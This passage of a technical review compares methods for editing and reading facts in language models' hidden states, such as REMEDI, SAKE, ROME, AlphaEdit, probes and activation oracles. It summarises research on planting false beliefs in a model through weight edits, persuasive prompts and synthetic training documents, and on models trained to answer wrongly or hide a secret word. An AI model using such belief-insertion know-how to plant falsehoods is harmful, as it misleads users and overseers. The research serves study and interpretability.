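REMEDI leaves the user to decide when an edit applies. Applying edits automatically, as ROME does, is harder because a representation editor needs a rule for recognizing relevant prompts. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) describes an editor with such a rule. For each fact, a language model writes about 100 paraphrases. SAKE then fits an affine map from the hidden states that lead to the old answer to those that lead to the new one. It applies the map only if the embedding of a new prompt (a vector summarizing the text) is within a threshold distance of the center of the paraphrases.

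A higher threshold catches more rewordings of the fact but also more unrelated prompts. The following table gives accuracy on the edited prompt, generality (success on paraphrases) and specificity (unrelated facts left unchanged) for 2,000 CounterFact edits. The last two columns give the percentage of 150 edits that survived prompts written to raise doubt.

| | Accuracy | Generality | Specificity | Prompt calls the new answer wrong | Prompt insists on the old answer |
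| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 (7 billion), SAKE | 97.70 | 82.03 | 85.59 | 92.00 | 98.67 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion), ROME | 99.95 | 68.20 | 93.48 | 1.33 | 23.33 |
| GPT-2 XL, SAKE | 97.00 | 84.85 | 84.52 | 98.67 | 98.67 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 99.55 | 73.70 | 82.67 | 33.33 | 14.00 |

On Llama 2, SAKE scores 14 points higher than ROME on generality but 8 points lower on specificity. A user who applies REMEDI by hand avoids this loss of specificity, but an automatic version probably wouldn't. The loss doesn't occur on every model, since on GPT-2 XL SAKE is slightly ahead of ROME on specificity too.

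SAKE's edits resist doubt much better than ROME's, and much better than a fact stated in the prompt, which survived at most 4% of the time. SAKE changes the hidden state of the prompt's final token after the last layer, when the doubts in the prompt have already had their effect. REMEDI edits the representation of a name in an early or middle layer, so the rest of the prompt can still influence the answer. Scialanga and colleagues did not test REMEDI, and their result gives little reason to expect it to resist doubt as well as SAKE does.

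### Weight editing since ROME

Later work has questioned ROME's rationale as well as its results. Meng and colleagues chose where to edit by tracing which hidden states matter for a fact, and took ROME's success there as evidence that middle feed-forward layers store facts. In GPT-2 XL, edits generalized best at layer 18, close to the layers tracing had identified. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues argue that a successful edit at one place doesn't show that the place is necessary or the best one to edit. They also present cases where editing elsewhere works better.

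REMEDI depends less on this dispute because Hernandez and colleagues chose its layers by trial rather than by tracing. But they assumed that the last token of an entity's name is the right place to intervene.

ROME, which was designed to edit one fact at a time, also breaks down when edits accumulate. In *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) edited the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 one fact after another, using the question-answering benchmark ZsRE. After ROME's edits, the model got 2.0% of the new facts and 0.7% of the unrelated ones right. With AlphaEdit, a successor that restricts weight changes to directions that should leave existing knowledge alone, it got 94.5% and 32.6% right.

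REMEDI can't fail this way, because each run starts from the original weights. But interference can return when edits are triggered automatically, even if the weights stay fixed. Yu and colleagues' own method edits hidden states and uses a small trained network to decide which tokens to change. On CounterFact, its specificity in Llama 3 fell from 83.1 with 2,000 edits to 76.6 with 5,000, though in Qwen2.5 it fell by only one point.

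AlphaEdit's high scores don't mean that the model treats the new facts as it treats others. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 false facts such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked it to write code for a smart oven, to estimate bakeries' maintenance budgets, and to defend the claim against another model over four turns. They compared three ways of inserting 24 such facts:

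- AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often inserted one aspect of a fact without the consequences.
- A persuasive system prompt, the best of 20, did well on the practical tasks, but the model often gave up the claim under pressure.
- Training on 40,000 synthetic documents that treat the fact as true often worked on both. It was weakest on blatant falsehoods, such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

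The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because each "fact" was a description several paragraphs long, which the researchers had to break into single sentences with a short subject and object. Generating the synthetic documents also cost about $80 per fact and took far more effort than a ROME or REMEDI edit.

Slocum and colleagues cite REMEDI as a related method but did not test it, so this too is evidence by analogy. They report that AlphaEdit works best with very short subjects and objects. This may be less of a problem for REMEDI, which accepts a whole sentence as the attribute and had some success with such sentences on the biographies. The larger concern remains, because CounterFact tests a REMEDI edit only on the next word and a short continuation, and an edit could pass both tests and still have no effect on the code for the oven.

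## Detecting what a model already attributes to an entity

To read a hidden state, REMEDI computes the same attribute directions it uses for editing but adds nothing to the model. Suppose a user wants to predict whether GPT-J will place London Bridge correctly. The editor turns "is located in London" into one direction and a rival attribute, "is located in Arizona", into another. A program runs GPT-J on the prompt, takes the hidden state at "Bridge", and computes its dot product with each direction, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding up the results. Hernandez and colleagues predict an error if the rival scores higher:

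h_entity · d_rival > h_entity · d_true, where d = W h_attr + b

In two dimensions, suppose the entity's hidden state is (1, 0), the direction for the true attribute is (1, 3), and the direction for the rival is (3, 2). The true attribute scores 1 and the rival scores 3, so the rule predicts an error.

The length of a direction affects the prediction, but the offset b doesn't, because it adds the same amount to both scores. If the true direction were (2, 1) and the rival (3, 9), the scores would be 2 and 3. The rule would again predict an error, although (2, 1) points in nearly the same direction as the entity's state and (3, 9) mostly points elsewhere. Dividing each score by its direction's length would prevent this, but the rule doesn't do so. This may happen in practice, since an attribute that needs a larger change to insert could get a longer direction and then score higher against every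 entity.

The two vectors can also come from different layers. For CounterFact, the directions come from the editor trained at layer 1, while the researchers chose the layer for the entity's state by how well it predicted errors. Later layers did slightly better, which makes sense because at layer 1 the model has hardly begun to retrieve information about the name.

### Two tests and five comparisons

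The first test is for errors in GPT-J's prior knowledge. GPT-J gets a CounterFact prompt with no other information, and it makes an error if it assigns a higher probability to the false value than to the true one. REMEDI computes one direction from the true fact and a rival direction from the false fact.

The second test looks for cases where GPT-J ignores context. The prompt first states the false fact, for example that London Bridge is in Arizona, and then asks about it. The right answer is now Arizona, so an error means that GPT-J still answers London. Both tests use the same editor, which was trained on prompts without this added context.

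Hernandez and colleagues compare REMEDI with five alternatives:

- Untransformed encodings use h_attr itself as the direction, without W and b.
- The fact probe learns to predict which facts are true from GPT-J's hidden states. It follows Li and colleagues, whose probe scored every possible state of a beaker and picked the highest, since only one can be true.
- The shortcut probe has the same form but learns to predict which answer GPT-J itself will prefer.
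- The random model is a GPT-J with random weights and its own trained editor. It checks whether the method detects something that GPT-J learned in training.
- The supervised skyline learns directly from examples of GPT-J's right and wrong answers. It needs labels that the other methods don't, so it serves as an upper reference point.

### F1 and phi

F1 combines two rates. Precision is the share of predicted errors that are real, recall is the share of real errors that the method predicts, and F1 is their harmonic mean. It ignores the correct answers that the method rightly leaves alone. The phi coefficient uses all four possible outcomes and measures the correlation between predictions and results. It is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing. With TP for errors caught, FP for false alarms, FN for errors missed and TN for correct answers left alone:

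F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

phi = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

| GPT-J | Prior knowledge: F1 | Prior knowledge: phi | Context: F1 | Context: phi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untransformed encodings | .34 | .17 | .34 | .08 |
| Fact probe | .33 | .21 | .38 | .18 |
| Shortcut probe | .53 | .43 | .40 | .21 |
| REMEDI | .39 | .26 | .42 | .24 |
| Random model | .54 | .09 | .51 | .04 |
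| Supervised skyline | .94 | .93 | .94 | .93 |

The random model has the highest F1 apart from the skyline, but only because it makes so many errors. It doesn't favor true values, so it should be wrong about half the time. Predicting an error for a random half of the records would then be right half the time and catch half of the errors, which gives an F1 of .50. The random model's phi of .09 shows how little is actually detected.

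GPT-J gets only 816 of the 5,000 test records wrong when it has no added context. The following counts are an illustration, chosen to fit REMEDI's F1 of .39 and phi of .26:

| | REMEDI predicts an error | REMEDI predicts no error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J is wrong | 334 | 482 |
| GPT-J is right | 566 | 3,618 |

On these numbers, 37% of the 900 warnings are correct, compared with an overall error rate of 16%. GPT-J is more than twice as likely as usual to be wrong when there is a warning, but most warnings are false and most errors get no warning. The predictions are right 79% of the time, compared with 84% for never predicting an error.

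On prior knowledge, REMEDI beats the fact probe but does much worse than the shortcut probe. On ignored context, it scores best, but it leads the shortcut probe by only .03, which could be chance. Hernandez and colleagues call the procedure "not extremely accurate", and the skyline shows that the errors are much more predictable than REMEDI's scores suggest.

### Does detection work in other models?

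The authors write that detection transfers effectively from training without context to tests with context in all three models. The phi coefficients for the other two don't support this:

| Phi | GPT-2 XL: prior knowledge | GPT-2 XL: context | Llama 2: prior knowledge | Llama 2: context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untransformed encodings | .11 | .05 | .00 | −.01 |
| Fact probe | .00 | .00 | .02 | −.03 |
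| Shortcut probe | −.02 | .05 | −.01 | .00 |
| REMEDI | .05 | .01 | .19 | .07 |

REMEDI barely detects ignored context in Llama 2 and doesn't detect it at all in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 XL, the untransformed encodings do better on both tests. The only score close to GPT-J's is .19, for prior knowledge in Llama 2.

It is also odd that the shortcut probe, which learns to predict the model's own answers, has a phi of .43 on GPT-J but roughly zero on the other two models. Perhaps something in the shared setup, such as the choice of layer, suited GPT-J better, in which case REMEDI's scores on the other two may also be too low. But for now, the evidence for detecting ignored context comes from one model.

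### Do prompt facts and trained facts share an encoding?

Hernandez and colleagues conclude that REMEDI finds "common encodings of background and contextual knowledge". Their evidence is that an editor trained without context also predicts when GPT-J will ignore its context. The random model's phi of .04 on the same test suggests that the signal comes from something GPT-J learned.

But the context test could work even if GPT-J encoded the two kinds of fact very differently. The rival in that test is the trained fact, London. If GPT-J's state for "Bridge" encodes London strongly, the rival scores high, and GPT-J is also more likely to answer London despite the prompt. The rule could then predict the error from prior knowledge alone, without reading Arizona from the state. None of the comparisons above rules this out. A control could compute the scores from a prompt that leaves out the sentence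 about Arizona. If phi stayed near .24, the test would give no evidence of how GPT-J encodes the prompt.

The biography edits are somewhat better evidence, because the same kind of vector works with and without a biography in the prompt. But this doesn't show that GPT-J builds a similar vector when it reads the biography.

More recent work also suggests that information from a prompt may not collect in one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes probes for the contents of boxes after a series of operations. In Llama 3.1 70B, the final token's hidden state did not consistently encode the overall result. These texts are harder than a single sentence about London Bridge, but they are more like long prompts in which facts change.

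### The need for a known answer

The main practical limit, as Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge, is that the user must already know the right attribute and a plausible rival. Someone who knows both can usually find the error more easily by running the prompt and comparing the probabilities of "London" and "Arizona", which is how the tests define an error. REMEDI's detector is therefore more useful for studying hidden states than for catching mistakes in use. A practical detector would have to produce the attribute itself.

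### Decoding a relation

One way to do this is to specify only the relation, such as "plays the instrument", and read the answer from the entity's state. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, a study that shares two authors with REMEDI, did this without training a probe. They treated everything GPT-J does between the state s at the end of a name and the final state o, from which it predicts the answer, as a function o = F(s). Near any particular s₀, a straight-line approximation to this function is:

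F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

J is a matrix of derivatives, which measure how much each number in o changes when a number in s changes slightly. The researchers average over eight examples of a relation to get one affine map for it. They multiply the map's matrix by a constant, because the approximation underestimates how much o changes, and pass the map's output through GPT-J's output layer to get a word. For Miles Davis, the map for "plays the instrument" should give "trumpet".

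This method doesn't need a known attribute and a rival, and it uses eight training records instead of thousands. But only 48% of the 47 relations tested had a map that reproduced GPT-J's answers for most entities. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, yet no linear method agreed with it more than 6% of the time on that relation, so a failed reading doesn't show that the model lacks the fact.

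They also tested whether the maps could recover a true fact when the model's output was false. Some prompts stated a false claim twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time. Others stated the claim once and told the model to repeat it exactly. For each kind of prompt, the table gives the percentage of 11,891 prompts for which the true answer ranked first and the percentage for which it ranked in the top three.

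| | True answer first | True answer in top three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated falsehood: GPT-J's output | 2% | 41% |
| Repeated falsehood: relation map | 54% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat: GPT-J's output | 3% | 25% |
| Instruction to repeat: relation map | 63% | 78% |

These results are much stronger than REMEDI's, but the problem is easier. The prompts cover only facts that GPT-J gets right without distracting text, so the test can't show how often the map produces an answer that GPT-J can't give on its own. The results also make the London explanation of REMEDI's context test more plausible, since the state for "England" often still encodes London even after "Oslo" has appeared twice in the prompt.

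### Reading facts from the prompt

Relation maps read what the model learned in training. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) instead reads facts stated in the prompt. Given "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", the method should return both facts, with each person matched to the right country. REMEDI could not read the first fact from this mention of Alice, because "Laos" comes after it.

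The method has two parts. The first is a set of probes for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each probe has one direction for every possible value and picks the value with the highest dot product. If every dot product falls below a threshold, the probe classifies the token as expressing no value, which REMEDI's two-way comparison can't do.

The second part decides which country belongs to which person. To find how the model represents this link, Feng and colleagues took a text about two people and shifted the hidden states until the model's answers about who lived where were no better than chance. They then looked for small changes to a name's state and a country's state that together made the right answer more probable again. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to capture the link. The method attaches each country to the name it matches best in those dimensions.

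Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2. Each text contains six facts about two people. The score is the number of facts in both the prediction and the truth, divided by the number of distinct facts in either. If only one country is wrong, the score is 5/7, or .71.

| | Asking the model | Probes |
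| --- | --- | --- |
| Template sentences | 1.00 | .99 |
| Short stories | .98 | .90 |
| Stories in Spanish | .78 | .78 |
| Short stories, after "Always answer the opposite" | .48 | .90 |
| Stories in Spanish, model trained to answer these wrongly | .00 | .68 |

The last two rows show context integration failures that the researchers deliberately caused, and the probes still recover most of the facts. Using the probes requires neither the right answer nor a chosen rival answer. However, they only recognize values from fixed lists of 14 to 60 items, and with three people the method has trouble telling the second from the third. The probes also showed some gender bias when a text gave someone an occupation that went against stereotype, though much less than the model's answers did. In those cases the representation itself is probably biased, so reading it more accurately wouldn't recover the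 truth.

### Asking questions about hidden states

A fixed list is unnecessary if another language model can describe the hidden state in words. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a language model, called the decoder, to take hidden states as input and answer questions about them. A user could ask what Anita's occupation is without supplying any candidates or preparing a probe for occupations.

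The decoder may answer from its own knowledge. If it can recover the name "London Bridge" from the hidden states, it can answer "London" whether or not the other model represents that fact. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on six kinds of question, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. With Llama 3.1, the LatentQA method got 64% right on average, and the same model also got 64% when given only the original text, without hidden states. With Ministral, the text alone gave higher accuracy, 68% against 61%. So high accuracy on these questions isn't evidence that a decoder reads the other model's knowledge.

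A fairer test uses facts that only the model under study was trained on. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, each with six attributes such as a favorite food. They then gave a model only "My name is" and one of the names, and passed its hidden states to an activation oracle, a decoder trained on about a million examples of varied tasks but not on the biographies.

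It adds each hidden state v to the state h of a placeholder token in its own prompt:

h_new = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

This resembles a REMEDI edit, except that the formula rescales v to the length of h, so an unusually long vector has no greater effect. The oracles for open models named the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained decoder. The one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low, but they show that some of the information came from the hidden states. The fine-tuned models may also have learned the facts only weakly, since they answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance when the same questions were put in yes-or-no form.

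The training recipe seems to work for other models too. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an oracle for Qwen2.5 that scored between 84% and 92.5% on three kinds of yes-or-no task it wasn't trained on. Guessing would score 50%.

Unlike REMEDI, activation oracles don't need a known attribute and a rival, but they don't reliably indicate when an answer is a guess. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. Oracles can also miss a concept that is present in the hidden state. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines this problem in fine-tuned oracles. An oracle's failure to mention a fact is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

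Repeating a question helps identify which of an oracle's answers are reliable. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle for a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never state. Single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, the agreed answer was right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. They also improved the training data and fed the oracle several layers at once, which raised its score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where chance is zero. They report that the improved oracles still frequently give made-up answers.

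Natural language autoencoders, a newer approach, check their descriptions during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that one model describes a hidden state in English and a second turns the description back into a vector, which training brings as close as possible to the original state. Like REMEDI's editor, the second model turns text into vectors that another model could use. But REMEDI's training rewards the vector's effect on the output, while the autoencoder's training rewards its resemblance to the original state. The autoencoder also needs no labeled facts, apart from the written summaries used in a first stage of training.

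A description can reconstruct the state fairly well and still contain false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of such claims and built tests closer to REMEDI's original aim, including one of whether a description reveals that a hint misled the model. Scores on all their tests rose early in training, but longer training lowered some of them.
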